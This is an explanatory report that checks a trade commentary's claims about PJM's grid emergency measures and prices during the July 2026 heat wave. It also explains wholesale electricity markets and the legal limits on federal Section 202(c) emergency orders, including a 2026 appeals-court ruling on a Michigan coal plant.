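# Federal emergency grid orders and the cost of power in summer 2026

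## The commentary and the terms needed to follow it

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage electricity grid and wholesale power market serving about 67 million people in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C. On 2 July 2026, during a heat wave, demand broke a record that had stood since 2006. There were no rolling blackouts, but PJM had help from two federal emergency orders under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the US Energy Secretary temporarily direct how companies use power plants, lines or other equipment.

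Matthew Green, a senior vice president at the consultancy TRC Companies, took the episode as a sign of a grid in trouble. Green made the case in *Alarm Bells Are Sounding for the Grid* (2026), a piece in POWER Magazine, which covers the electricity industry for a trade readership. The piece went out on 10 August in *T&D Power Direct* (2026), the magazine's newsletter on transmission and distribution. POWER labels it "Commentary" and lists nothing else on Green's author page, so the claims are Green's own and not findings by the magazine's reporters.

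Green also has a professional stake in the conclusion that utilities should plan differently. TRC sells planning advice to utilities, including the "probabilistic planning" that Green recommends, and helps them justify their spending to regulators. It launched the practice in March 2025 with Green in charge. TRC's marketing playbook for utilities draws much the same contrast between old and new planning methods as the commentary does. WSP (2026), a Montreal engineering group, announced in February that it had completed its purchase of TRC. The author note gives Green's job and employer, and Green refers openly to the firm's work for utilities. The stake is a reason to examine the recommendation closely, but less of a reason to doubt the figures for 2 July, which anyone can check against market data.

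### The argument

Green's case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. PJM got through 2 July only with emergency measures. Green lists the two Section 202(c) orders, a recall of generators from scheduled maintenance, emergency cuts in demand, a halving of operating reserves in one day to about 5,100 megawatts, and day-ahead prices above $2,000 per megawatt-hour in parts of the region.
2. Such measures have become routine. By Green's count July brought the third federal emergency intervention for PJM in 2026, among dozens of orders for grid operators across North America, and PJM had another request in as Green wrote.
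3. A system that needs such measures routinely is at its ceiling.
4. Customers paid triple.
5. So the system kept running but affordability failed, and utilities must plan differently.

Green states the second and third premises in two short sentences: "When federal emergency powers become routine operating procedure, the system is not holding up" and "It is operating at its ceiling." On cost, Green writes that "the customers who kept their lights on paid triple for the privilege" and concludes from this that "the event that operations survived is one that affordability did not".

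Maria Torres of Yes Energy, a company that sells power-market data, used a similar phrase in *Queue the Fireworks* (Torres, 2026). On 2 July, before the day's peak, Torres wrote that one could call the orders "trending toward standard operating procedure rather than a rare escape hatch". This is much more tentative than Green's version five weeks later. Although Green's sentence begins with "when", Green's argument depends on the powers already being routine. Torres's post also gives the count of three, but only for orders that concern data centers' backup power.

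Two items on Green's list, falling reserves and rising prices, are symptoms of a tight day rather than measures anyone ordered. More importantly, Green gives no separate argument for premise 3. An operator might ask for emergency powers often because it has no other options left, or because asking has little downside and running short would be a disaster, and the number of requests doesn't show which. Green also doesn't define "ceiling".

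The problem with premise 4 is that the tripling refers to two different things. In the list, day-ahead wholesale prices in parts of PJM's territory tripled compared with a similar peak a year earlier. A few lines later, the claim is that customers paid triple. Whether the second claim follows from the first depends on how wholesale prices affect household bills, which Green doesn't explain. The planning advice depends less on these claims than it appears to. A utility could decide to test its investments against many possible futures, rather than a single forecast, without believing that the grid had hit a ceiling or that anyone had paid triple.

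Green mentions data centers only once, as the target of one of the two July orders. The first order, an emissions waiver, let power plants exceed the limits in their pollution permits. The second, a backup-generation order, let PJM direct large customers such as data centers to run their own generators. Green calls this "forced curtailment of data centers onto backup generation".

They also contribute to the growth in the forecasts that Green cites, without naming them, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards for the grid. NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years and winter peak demand by 245. Green quotes a NERC official, John Moura, on the need for better risk analysis, and passes on Moura's advice to treat "large loads" as part of system planning. POWER Magazine's own news story on the forecasts,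 *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* (2026), identifies these loads as data centers for artificial intelligence and the digital economy generally, which account for most of the projected growth.

The same story clarifies Green's reference to load projections "revised upward 65% in a single year". NERC raised its estimate of ten-year *growth* in winter peak demand by 65%, from 149 gigawatts to 245. Its forecast of total demand rose by much less.

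The pressures Green names include extreme weather, cyber threats, and the rooftop solar, batteries and car chargers that customers install faster than utilities can absorb them. Green does not blame data centers for the tripled price.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the balance of the grid

A megawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment. A megawatt-hour is a unit of energy, equal to one megawatt sustained for one hour. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours, when left on for five hours. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.

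The July record, preliminarily estimated at more than 168,000 megawatts, therefore measures peak demand, not the total electricity people used that day. Prices are quoted per unit of energy. A price of $2,000 per megawatt-hour equals $2 per kilowatt-hour, the unit on household bills. At that price, running the bulb for five hours would cost 40 cents.

PJM is a grid operator, officially called a regional transmission organization. It owns neither the power plants nor the lines. PJM's *Planning for the Future* compares the role to that of an air traffic controller, who directs planes that belong to other people. Its control room staff forecast demand for each hour, call on the cheapest plants first, and adjust the plants' output through the day while keeping every line within its safe limit. In January 2024, PJM managed more than 1,400 generating units and 88,000 miles of line, according to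 its *Power in Balance* (2024).

The work is continuous because the grid can store only a little electricity, so plants have to produce power at the moment customers use it. Operators monitor the balance through the frequency of the current, which in the United States should stay at 60 cycles a second. If customers draw more than the plants supply, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, it rises. When the frequency strays too far, plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens any shortage and can black out a whole region. An operator with no other options will cut off some customers, a group at a time, to keep power on for the rest. These cuts are called rolling blackouts, and PJM avoided them in July.

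Small mismatches come and go all day, and PJM pays some suppliers to correct them within seconds. Operating reserves are for bigger shocks, such as the sudden loss of a large generator, a use that PJM's *Ancillary Services Market* likens to a heavy tip of a scale. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, or FERC, which regulates the wholesale markets, recognizes several grades of reserve:

- Spinning reserves are spare output at plants that are already running.
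- Non-spinning reserves are plants that can start quickly, typically within 10 minutes, and customers who can cut their use as fast.
- Supplemental reserves take longer to arrive.

A fall in reserves leaves less protection against the next breakdown but does not itself cut off anyone's power. The same fall therefore matters more when plants are failing than when they are all running well. Reserves on two dates are comparable only if both totals include the same grades of reserve.

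In demand response, factories, shops or households agree to cut their electricity use when the grid operator calls on them, in return for payment. Cutting demand by a hundred megawatts helps balance the grid as much as generating another hundred megawatts. PJM calls the emergency form load management. It can look much like a backup-generation order, since a large customer stops drawing on the grid in both cases, but in demand response the customer has signed up and gets paid. Under a backup-generation order, the operator's authority to direct the customer comes from the Energy Secretary.

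### How the wholesale market sets a price

PJM runs two linked markets for energy. In the day-ahead market, as FERC describes it, plant owners offer to produce electricity in each hour of the following day. PJM picks the cheapest mix of offers that covers expected demand, and the result is a financial commitment. In the real-time market, PJM updates its instructions every few minutes as weather, plant output and demand differ from the forecast.

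The real-time market settles only the differences. Suppose a utility buys 100 megawatt-hours for a certain hour at a day-ahead price of $200 each, and its customers end up using 110. It pays $200 for each of the first 100 and the real-time price for the other 10. If the real-time price jumps to $2,000, ten times the day-ahead price, the utility's cost for the hour doubles from $20,000 to $40,000. A day-ahead spike, the kind Green cites, raises the buyer's cost more because it applies to nearly everything bought for that hour, except what the buyer has already secured at a fixed price.

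Every plant that sells power in the same place and hour gets the same price, which is set by the most expensive plant needed to meet demand. For example, a small grid might have 500 megawatts on offer at $30 per megawatt-hour, another 400 at $50 and a final 200 at $600. If demand is 890 megawatts, the price is $50. If demand rises about 2%, to 910 megawatts, the $600 plant has to start and everyone receives $600, twelve times as much. Real markets have many more offers, but prices still climb steeply among the most expensive ones, so a tripled price is a poor guide to how much demand grew or how much more it cost to run the whole fleet.

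Prices also differ from place to place because power lines can carry only so much. When the line from a cheap plant to a city is full, the city has to use a more expensive plant nearby, so the price rises there and stays low at the other end of the line. Engineers call this congestion. PJM's *Locational Marginal Pricing* compares it to a taxi fare that goes up in heavy traffic. The price at each point on the grid combines the costs of the next unit of energy, congestion and energy lost along the wires. Green's figure of more than $2,000 is for "parts of the footprint", meaning parts of PJM's territory, so it doesn't apply to all 67 million people there.

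PJM pays suppliers for energy and, separately, for capacity, which is a promise to be available in a future year. PJM compares capacity to a shop's parking lot, which needs enough spaces for the busiest shopping day even if many are empty the rest of the time. Power plants can sell this promise at auction, and so can demand response providers, who promise to use less power. The price is in dollars per megawatt-day. At a hypothetical price of $300, a plant that commits 100 megawatts earns 100 × $300 × 365, or just under $11 million a year. It faces penalties if it fails to deliver.

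Utilities pass capacity costs on to their customers, as FERC notes in its guide to these markets. PJM holds its main capacity auction before the year it covers begins, three years before under the usual design. The heat of 2 July could therefore push up energy prices that day but could not change the capacity price already set for that summer.

### Wholesale prices and retail bills

Wholesale prices are what utilities and other suppliers pay for power in bulk. Retail prices are what homes and businesses pay, and they cover more than wholesale costs. *Electricity Costs Explained* (2026) divides an Ohio bill into four parts: generation, transmission over high-voltage lines, distribution over local wires, and riders, which are charges the state regulator has approved for particular purposes. Only the generation part comes from PJM's markets for energy, capacity and grid-support services. If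 generation made up half of a bill, and its price tripled for the whole month and the customer paid the full increase, the bill would double.

Changes in wholesale power prices don't immediately reach many households' bills. Six states (Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania) and Washington, D.C. let customers choose who supplies their power, and they account for about 70% of the demand on PJM's grid. Customers there who don't choose a supplier get default service, for which the local utility buys the power. PJM (2026) explains in a paper for state officials that most default service programs use fixed-rate contracts of one to three years. Many also stagger their purchases, so a customer's rate blends prices from several rounds of buying. Most of the other states in the region keep the older model, in which the utility owns power plants and a state commission sets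 rates based on the utility's costs.

On a day when the wholesale price triples, a household on a fixed default rate still pays the same for each kilowatt-hour. The supplier that promised the rate takes the loss, unless it has protected itself, and will probably ask for more in the next round of contracts. These households eventually pay for expensive summers, but months later and averaged with cheaper periods. A business whose contract follows the hourly market pays for the spike on its next bill.

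## The heat wave of 1 to 3 July 2026 on the PJM grid

PJM started preparing a week ahead. At 11:30 on 25 June it issued a hot weather alert for 30 June to 3 July, asking the owners of plants and lines to put off maintenance where they could. Half an hour later it recalled every generator that was out for maintenance. According to the recall message in PJM's July operations log (2026), owners had until just after midnight on 29 June, and PJM would treat any maintenance that ran past then as a forced outage, the category for breakdowns. A PJM statement relayed by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, gives the deadline as 3 July. The log is probably more reliable because it contains the wording that owners received.

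In May PJM expected summer demand to peak at about 156,400 megawatts. By 26 June it was forecasting more than 160,000 megawatts for 2 July, according to *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*, an account of the heat wave by the grid-data company Grid Status. On 29 June PJM told its members that it had asked for a backup-generation order. The Energy Department granted that order and the emissions waiver the next day, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), written for ReliabilityFirst, the regional body that oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory. Both took effect on 1 July, and the department later extended them through 6 July.

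Also on 30 June, PJM issued an alert for 1 July that corresponds to level 1 on NERC's three-level Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) scale. At level 3, power cuts to ordinary customers are imminent or under way. PJM repeated the level 1 alert for 2 and 3 July.

Demand on 1 July peaked at about 161,600 megawatts, and PJM met it without calling on demand response. The heat wave's first reserve shortage came later that evening, the day before the record. Between about 8 and 9 p.m., as the sun went down, PJM's dispatch software repeatedly showed reserves below the required amount. Smoker and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, attribute the shortage to overloaded lines and solar output that fell faster than PJM had anticipated.

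### The peak of 2 July

The next day was the hottest. The region's average temperature, weighted by demand, reached 97°F. That was an all-time record, according to *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), a review that PJM's senior manager of dispatch gave to a PJM committee a week later.

PJM first called for demand cuts at 11:30. Fifteen minutes later it was short of reserves again, this time because generators had tripped offline, and took about ten minutes to recover. It then called on the remaining customers in stages through the afternoon.

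*Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) divides these customers into two classes by how they make their cuts. The emergency class consists of customers who switch to their own generators and whose permits allow this only after PJM declares EEA level 2. Everyone else is in the pre-emergency class and has the same obligation to cut when called. Within each class, customers get 30 minutes, one hour or two hours of notice. Baker's times for the two days are as follows.

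| Day | Class and notice | PJM called | Cuts due | PJM released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Pre-emergency, 2 hours | 11:30 | 13:30 | 21:30 |
| 2 July | Pre-emergency, 1 hour | 12:30 | 13:30 | 21:30 |
| 2 July | Pre-emergency, 30 minutes, eastern zones | 15:45 | 16:15 | 21:30 |
| 2 July | Pre-emergency, 30 minutes, western zones | 16:45 | 17:15 | 21:30 |
| 2 July | Emergency, all notice periods | 17:00 | 17:30, 18:00 and 19:00 | 21:00 |
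| 3 July | Pre-emergency, 1 and 2 hours | 11:00 | 12:00 and 13:00 | 21:00 |
| 3 July | Pre-emergency, 30 minutes | 13:00 | 13:30 | 21:00 |
| 3 July | Emergency, all notice periods | 14:00 | 14:30, 15:00 and 16:00 | 20:45 |

More generators tripped around 17:00 on 2 July, when demand was close to its peak. At 17:00 PJM declared EEA level 2 and called the emergency class. At 17:18 it declared a maximum generation emergency in the eastern and southern parts of its territory, and at 17:32 it warned utilities there that it might direct large customers to switch to their backup generators. At 17:36 PJM issued a "Deploy All Resources" order for the areas around Baltimore and Washington and for Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia. Under this order, every running plant goes to full output and every idle one starts as soon as it can.

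Metered demand peaked at 162,713 megawatts at 17:55. PJM ended the backup-generator warning at 20:20 without having used the generators, and it ended the other steps over the next 70 minutes.

### The second round on 3 July

Demand was lower on 3 July, when many offices closed for the Independence Day holiday. Dajewski puts that day's peak at about 159,400 megawatts. But the worst heat had moved east, toward the cities that PJM was already struggling to supply, and about as many generators were out as on 2 July.

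PJM therefore called for cuts earlier, from 11:00, to build up reserves for the evening. It declared EEA level 2 again at 14:00, three hours earlier than on 2 July. At 17:03 it declared a maximum generation emergency for the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas only, and at 17:22 it issued a second backup-generator warning, this time just for Dominion. It withdrew both at 19:50. Thunderstorms and cooler air brought demand down over the weekend.

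PJM reports demand response of about 6,113 megawatts on 2 July and 5,037 on 3 July. These figures are estimates, not measurements, that PJM received from the companies that manage the participating customers. They are averaged over the hours in which the customers must be available.

### Two figures for the same peak

Peak demand on 2 July exceeded PJM's 2006 record of 165,563 megawatts by one measure but not by another. The metered peak, the most demand that PJM served, was about 162,700 megawatts, nearly 2,900 below the record. The unrestricted peak adds back the electricity use that customers cut through demand response. PJM estimates it at 168,158 megawatts for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m., about 2,600 above the record. Green's "more than 168,000 MW" refers to the unrestricted peak.

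The metered figure also varies slightly by source, though all the figures are below the 2006 record. The 162,713 megawatts is the highest instantaneous reading, while *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026) describes the 2006 record as an "hourly integrated" peak, meaning an average over an hour. For the top hour of 2 July, Energy GPS's *PJM's Summer Search* (2026) gives 162,200 megawatts and Grid Status gives 162,500.

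The 2006 figure is partly a reconstruction. PJM has since taken in more utilities, and it raises the old record to include what their customers were using that day. In July 2011 the record was 158,448 megawatts, according to *PJM Heats Up Record Peak Demand*, a post on a personal blog (Hanger, 2011). The present figure of 165,563 megawatts is about 7,100 higher and, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Electricity demand in the eastern US surged from heat wave*, reflects PJM's current territory. PJM did not serve that much load in 2006, but the adjusted figure allows a fairer comparison with 2026.

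It's less clear whether the 2006 figure includes demand response. PJM's ranked list of summer peaks gives about 161,300 megawatts for June 2025, but the metered peak was about 160,200, so the list probably adds avoided demand back. If so, the unrestricted figure is the right one to compare with the 2006 figure.

The estimate may add back too much. PJM hasn't explained the calculation, but subtracting 6,113 from 168,158 leaves 162,045, which is close to the hourly metered figures. PJM appears to have taken the metered average for the hour and added all the cuts that the companies had told it to expect. If so, the estimate includes some customers whose cuts were not yet due. Emergency customers with one hour's notice had until 18:00, and those with two hours' notice had until 19:00.

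Customers cut less power than they promised in summer 2025. PJM's review (2025) found that companies delivered smaller reductions than they had reported in advance. S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025) put overall performance at 67%, against more than 90% historically.

By the calculation above, the 2026 peak is a record if customers delivered at least 3,518 of the expected 6,113 megawatts, or about 58%. If they delivered 67%, as in 2025, the peak would be about 166,100 megawatts, a record by less than 600. This comparison is rough because PJM measured the 2025 figure against what customers had committed to deliver, not what companies expected on the day. The 2026 peak is therefore likely a record, but the margin could be much smaller than published.

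PJM spokesperson Dan Lockwood told Micek (2026), a reporter at S&P Global, on 10 July that the new peak "needs to be verified", which would take 60 days. Baker gives 14 September as the deadline for the meter data that would establish how much customers cut their power use. It is unclear whether PJM has since confirmed or revised the peak, or what the September data showed, so 168,158 megawatts is best treated as an estimate.

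Even a confirmed figure would leave out some of the cuts in demand. PJM's large customers pay charges based on their use during the five highest peaks of the year, so factories cut back on days that look likely to set one of those peaks, whether or not PJM asks them to. Grid Status saw signs of this in American Electric Power's territory, which includes much of Ohio's industry. Demand there rose only 1% over the afternoon of 2 July, compared with 7% in Dominion's territory.

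### Missing plants and full lines

At the peak on 2 July, 18,363 megawatts of generation was out of service, up from 14,856 at the previous day's peak. Micek gives 12,800 as the average for the ten highest summer peak days of the last three years. Outages on 2 July were about 5,600 megawatts above that average, almost as much as all the demand response that PJM called. With outages at their usual level, PJM might have needed far less demand response from customers, although extra generation in Illinois would have done little for Washington if the transmission lines between them were full.

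The total for missing capacity may include plants that did not break down that day but missed the deadline to return from maintenance, because the recall turned overdue maintenance into forced outages. Dajewski groups the outages by cause, including faulty equipment, hot air (which reduces the output of some plants) and emissions limits, but has no category for late returns.

Coal and gas supplied most of the extra power. EPRINC's *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), a chart from an energy research group, shows coal rising from 14.3 gigawatts the week before to 24.2, and gas from 43.6 to 55.0. Wind and solar together stayed at 7.5. These figures look like averages over a longer period, because they are too low for the peak hour, when PJM was serving more than 162 gigawatts.

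According to Dajewski's figures, net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, was 148,990 megawatts when demand peaked on 2 July, so wind and solar were supplying roughly 13,700 megawatts. Net load rose to 153,498 megawatts that evening as solar output fell. Other sources therefore had to supply about 4,500 megawatts more after demand had started to fall, which helps explain why PJM kept customers on reduced use until 21:30.

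PJM also canceled about 4,000 megawatt-hours of firm exports to its neighbors, which have the highest transmission priority, and about 22,500 megawatt-hours of non-firm exports. For part of 3 and 4 July it was a net importer. At the same time, it had to turn away about 12,200 megawatt-hours of scheduled imports to relieve its overloaded lines.

The worst bottleneck was on the lines carrying power from the west into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas. PJM capped the flow over groups of these lines because, above a certain level, the loss of one line could make the voltage collapse. Over the week PJM also issued 68 local warnings about lines and equipment that would be overloaded, or voltages that would fall too low, if something else failed. Many of the warnings in PJM's log have a note that no generation or switching was available to fix the problem, so if the failure happened,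 PJM's remaining option would have been to cut customers off.

Several of the most congested lines and transformers feed northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Grid Status found that prices at a data center site there were often more than $500 per megawatt-hour above the average for Dominion's territory. It also found severe congestion in rural southwestern Delaware, caused by a shortage of lines and local generation on the peninsula.

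PJM was missing generators across the whole region, and in the southeast it also couldn't deliver all the power it had. Together, these two problems led to the local steps on both evenings, including the backup-generator warnings.

### How far PJM used the emissions waiver

The waiver, Order No. 202-26-32, applied to 51 plants with 594 generating units and about 20.4 gigawatts of capacity. Only 94 of those units, at 17 plants, ran past their permit limits, and their combined capacity was about 3.25 gigawatts. Their owners reported 1,107 hours of running past the limits, an average of just under 12 hours per unit if the total counts each unit separately.

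That is about one in six of the units covered, and their capacity equals 2% of the metered peak. Dajewski told the committee that PJM used every available generator on 2 July, as Micek reported, and 3.25 gigawatts is more than half of the demand response PJM expected that day. The small share therefore doesn't mean that PJM could have done without these units. But the 3.25 gigawatts includes the capacity of every unit that exceeded its limits at some point while the order was in force. PJM's review doesn't give the amount that was running on the waiver at 17:55 on 2 July.

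### The commentary's list against the record

There were two federal orders, as Green says, but PJM used only one. PJM warned twice that it might move data centers and other large customers onto backup generators, but never did. Green accurately describes the order as "authorizing" the move, though a reader could easily think it happened.

Green is also right about the maintenance recall and the emergency demand response. PJM ordered the recall on its own initiative, five days before the federal orders. It called both classes of demand response on both days, so Green slightly understates their use by mentioning only one activation.

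Green's figure of about 5,100 megawatts for operating reserves is harder to check, because Dajewski's review gives no total. *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026), by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, puts reserves during the hottest hours at roughly 6,500 megawatts above the requirement. The association's members pay PJM's prices and dispute its warnings of scarcity. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same hours and the same grades of reserve.

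Green also lists a spike in day-ahead prices. McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs* that spot prices passed $2,500 per megawatt-hour in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas that week, but those spot prices don't confirm Green's day-ahead figure.

The list leaves out the canceled exports and the emergency steps around Baltimore, Washington and Dominion. Both would have supported Green's argument that the day was difficult. But the local steps also show that part of the problem was getting power to one area, whereas Green describes a single system at its limit.

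## What the law counts as a grid emergency

The Energy Secretary had to determine that an emergency existed on PJM's grid before issuing the July orders. The Secretary has made the same determination about a Michigan coal plant whose owner had spent years preparing to close it, and a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that this went beyond the law. A heat wave and a planned retirement both led to orders under Section 202(c), so a simple count of emergency orders combines very different situations.

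### The statute and the 1981 rule

Congress enacted Section 202(c) in 1935 and has not changed its main wording since. It first gave the emergency power to the Federal Power Commission. When Congress created the Energy Department in 1977, it moved most of the commission's electricity work to FERC but gave the emergency power to the Energy Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. FERC is an independent commission, while the Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet. The Secretary can act without a request or a hearing.

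The power applies in wartime, and at other times when the Secretary determines that an emergency exists because of:

- a sudden increase in demand for electricity
- a shortage of electricity
- a shortage of facilities to generate or transmit it
- a shortage of fuel or water for power plants
- "other causes"

The statute doesn't define "emergency", and only the first cause on its list has to be sudden. A shortage of power plants usually takes years to develop, and "other causes" could be almost anything. So a lawyer can argue either that the list gives "emergency" a broad meaning or that the word's ordinary meaning limits everything on the list.

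In an emergency, the Secretary may require "such temporary connections of facilities and such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity as the Secretary judges best. The Congressional Research Service takes this to cover almost any temporary change in how the grid operates. From 2000 to 2024 the department used this authority to run particular plants or to connect the main Texas grid to its neighbors. In May 2025 it ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around power lines. The department doesn't appear to have ordered a plant to produce less.

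An emergency order to run a plant can conflict with the plant's pollution limits. In 2015 Congress amended the section so that the order takes priority and an owner who exceeds a limit to comply is not liable. Under the amendment, orders that create such a conflict can last at most 90 days and apply only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and the department must keep environmental harm as low as practicable. But the Secretary can renew an order for another 90 days as often as the department considers necessary. The 90-day limit doesn't apply to orders that don't conflict with environmental rules.

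The department's own regulations, issued in 1981, define the power more narrowly. The department explained at the time that a utility could seek help during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself". It was concerned that utilities would rely on emergency orders instead of building enough plants. It was not considering cases in which the Secretary orders a plant to stay open even though its owner, its state and its grid operator all think the long-term problem is solved.

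### Three kinds of order

The Energy Department now uses the same section for three quite different purposes.

| Kind of order | Who asks | Usual length | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions waiver | A grid operator or utility | Hours or days, occasionally much longer | Lets plants exceed pollution limits when reliability requires it |
| Backup-generation order | A grid operator | Days, around a storm or heat wave | Lets the operator direct large customers to run their own generators |
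| Retention order | Nobody outside the department, as far as the record shows | 90 days, then repeated renewals | Keeps a plant available after its planned retirement date |

Emissions waivers can last a few hours or more than a year. In September 2023, one covered 17 generating units in Texas for four hours on each of two days. From June 2017 to March 2019, another allowed two coal units in Virginia to exceed mercury limits when the grid needed them, while a utility built a transmission project. A grid operator may also request a waiver and never use it. In July 2025, PJM requested one for the oil-fired H.A. Wagner plant in Maryland, which PJM estimated could run for only 80 more hours that year under its sulfur dioxide limits. When PJM asked for an extension in October, it estimated that about 80 hours were still left, so the plant had probably not run in between.

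Backup-generation orders are new. On 22 January 2026, as a winter storm approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators that the department would issue such orders if the grid's own plants were insufficient and the backup generators belonged to noncritical facilities, which would exclude hospitals, for example. Seven grid operators requested and received these orders that winter.

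Retention orders began in May 2025 and have since covered seven plants. *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), a litigation summary by the law firm Jones Day, includes five of them, in Michigan, Indiana, Colorado and Washington state. The other two are a coal plant in Florida and the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, which burns gas and oil and is on PJM's grid. PJM had approved Eddystone's retirement without finding a reliability risk. It apparently did not ask for the order but issued a statement supporting it afterward.

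A request from a grid operator is evidence that the people running the grid were worried about a particular day or season. That makes it much more useful for Green's argument about a grid at its ceiling than a retention order that nobody requested, which is mainly evidence of the department's view.

### The plant that Michigan had planned to close

The J.H. Campbell plant in West Olive, Michigan, belongs mainly to Consumers Energy, a private utility. It has a capacity of 1,420 megawatts, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-22*, and was due to close on 31 May 2025. Consumers Energy had worked on the closure for several years with the state's utility regulator and with the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in all or part of 15 states, including most of Michigan. The regulator and MISO both approved the plan after finding that the replacement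 sources would more than make up for the lost output, meet reliability standards, cost less and pollute less.

On 23 May, eight days before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep the plant available until 21 August. It also told MISO to use "economic dispatch", meaning the plant should run when it was cheaper than the alternatives, according to the order as quoted in a legal filing by Earthjustice (2025) for environmental groups. Campbell therefore didn't have to run around the clock, but it had to have workers and coal ready. Klass and Owen (2026) write in *The President and the Power Grid* that Consumers Energy had to rehire staff and buy coal at inflated prices, and that the department had never before issued a Section 202(c) order on its own initiative.

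Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations sued. Consumers Energy joined the case, but only to protect its right to recover its costs from customers.

The government had to show that the Midwest faced an emergency and that keeping Campbell open was a reasonable response to it. To show the emergency, it relied on NERC's assessment for summer 2025, which put MISO at "elevated risk" of running short of operating reserves when demand was high or output was low. The Department of Energy (2025) also pointed to earlier plant closures in Michigan, including the Big Rock Point and Palisades nuclear plants, though Big Rock Point had shut down in 1997. It said Campbell's closure would further reduce the supply of plants that can run on demand. This is a different measure from the one the state used. A mix of replacements can have more total capacity than a coal plant but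 less that an operator can turn on during a windless evening.

The department's legal argument was much broader. In a brief that Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported on in March 2026, it argued that an emergency need not be imminent and that the Secretary did not have to prepare any particular analysis or weigh alternatives. At the hearing on 15 May, the government's lawyer, Robert Stander, told the judges that Congress had left it to the Secretary alone to decide "how much risk is too much risk", S&P Global reported. The challengers replied that the power was meant for imminent emergencies with no other solution, according to Inside Climate News. They didn't deny that the grid faced long-term challenges, but said other authorities were responsible for addressing them.

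### How the court read "emergency"

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the challengers on 11 September 2026. Its decision in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) vacated, or canceled, the May 2025 order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote the opinion.

Pillard concluded from the text that an emergency requires an identified risk of a substantial shortfall that calls for immediate action. Pillard also inferred from the order of Section 202's provisions that Congress meant 202(c) to be the last resort. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily through grid operators such as PJM and MISO. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a company to connect to others and sell them power, but only if a state or utility asks.

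The third step concerned the division of authority between the states and the federal government. For nearly a century, states have decided which power plants open and close, while the federal government has regulated wholesale sales and interstate transmission. Pillard reasoned that if the Secretary could declare an emergency over any general risk of shortage, the department could choose its preferred plants in any state and ignore the state's own planning. The court therefore held that the risk must require an immediate response from the Energy Department "in particular", not one the states could provide.

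The evidence for Campbell did not meet this test. The Climate Litigation Database's case summary, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, reports that the court found only "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall". The department had not specified how severe or likely the shortfall was, or when and where it might happen. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) also quotes the court's objection that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market.

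Parts of the court's history are oversimplified. The Virginia waiver lasted almost 21 months and concerned missing transmission, which does not fit Pillard's statement that until now the government had used the power for short-term crises such as war and extreme weather. The better distinction is probably that the Virginia order was issued on request and had a natural end, when the transmission project was ready.

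### Three cases on either side of the line

PJM was roughly two days away from a record peak in demand when the department granted the July orders on 30 June. The government would call this an emergency, and the court almost certainly would too. PJM could say when demand would peak, roughly how high, and where. It had also asked for help, which matters because Pillard said the power is for occasions when states, utilities and grid operators are unable or unwilling to respond. PJM needed the federal government to waive emissions rules because it can't excuse a power plant from its pollution limits itself.

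The backup-generation order is a slightly harder case, because states regulate electricity service to retail customers, and someone could argue that a state should arrange for those customers to use their generators. That argument seems weak with two days to go and more than a dozen jurisdictions involved. The court didn't address backup-generation orders. It vacated an order that the department had issued on its own initiative, and its reasoning doesn't threaten short orders that a grid operator requests for a forecast heat wave. If a grid operator made the same request every summer because its region had not built enough plants, the request might eventually conflict with the 1981 rule.

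Suppose a coal plant is closing next week and its replacement is already built, which is a simplified version of Campbell. On the government's reading, the closure can contribute to a shortage of generating facilities if the region as a whole is short of plants that run on demand. On the court's reading, it isn't an emergency, because the state has already considered the risk and dealt with it. If the replacement plant burned down a few days before the closure, the risk would be sudden and specific, but the owner and the state could postpone the closure themselves. The department would have a good case for stepping in only if they could not or would not.

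**A shortage projected for 2030.** In July 2025 the Energy Department projected that demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, including 50 for data centers. It estimated that demand would exceed supply for 8.1 hours a year on the current grid. By 2030 that would rise to 817 hours if 104 gigawatts of plants retired as their owners had announced, and to about 270 if none retired. Even by these estimates, keeping all of those plants open would prevent only about two-thirds of those hours.

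The department wrote that the hours were not a forecast of blackouts. It expected grid operators to prevent growth on that scale from endangering the system, so the figures represent "unrealizable AI and data center load growth", or new demand that the grid couldn't serve. Under the court's test, such demand isn't an emergency, because states and utilities have years to build plants or refuse connections. The government's reading has no obvious limit that would exclude it.

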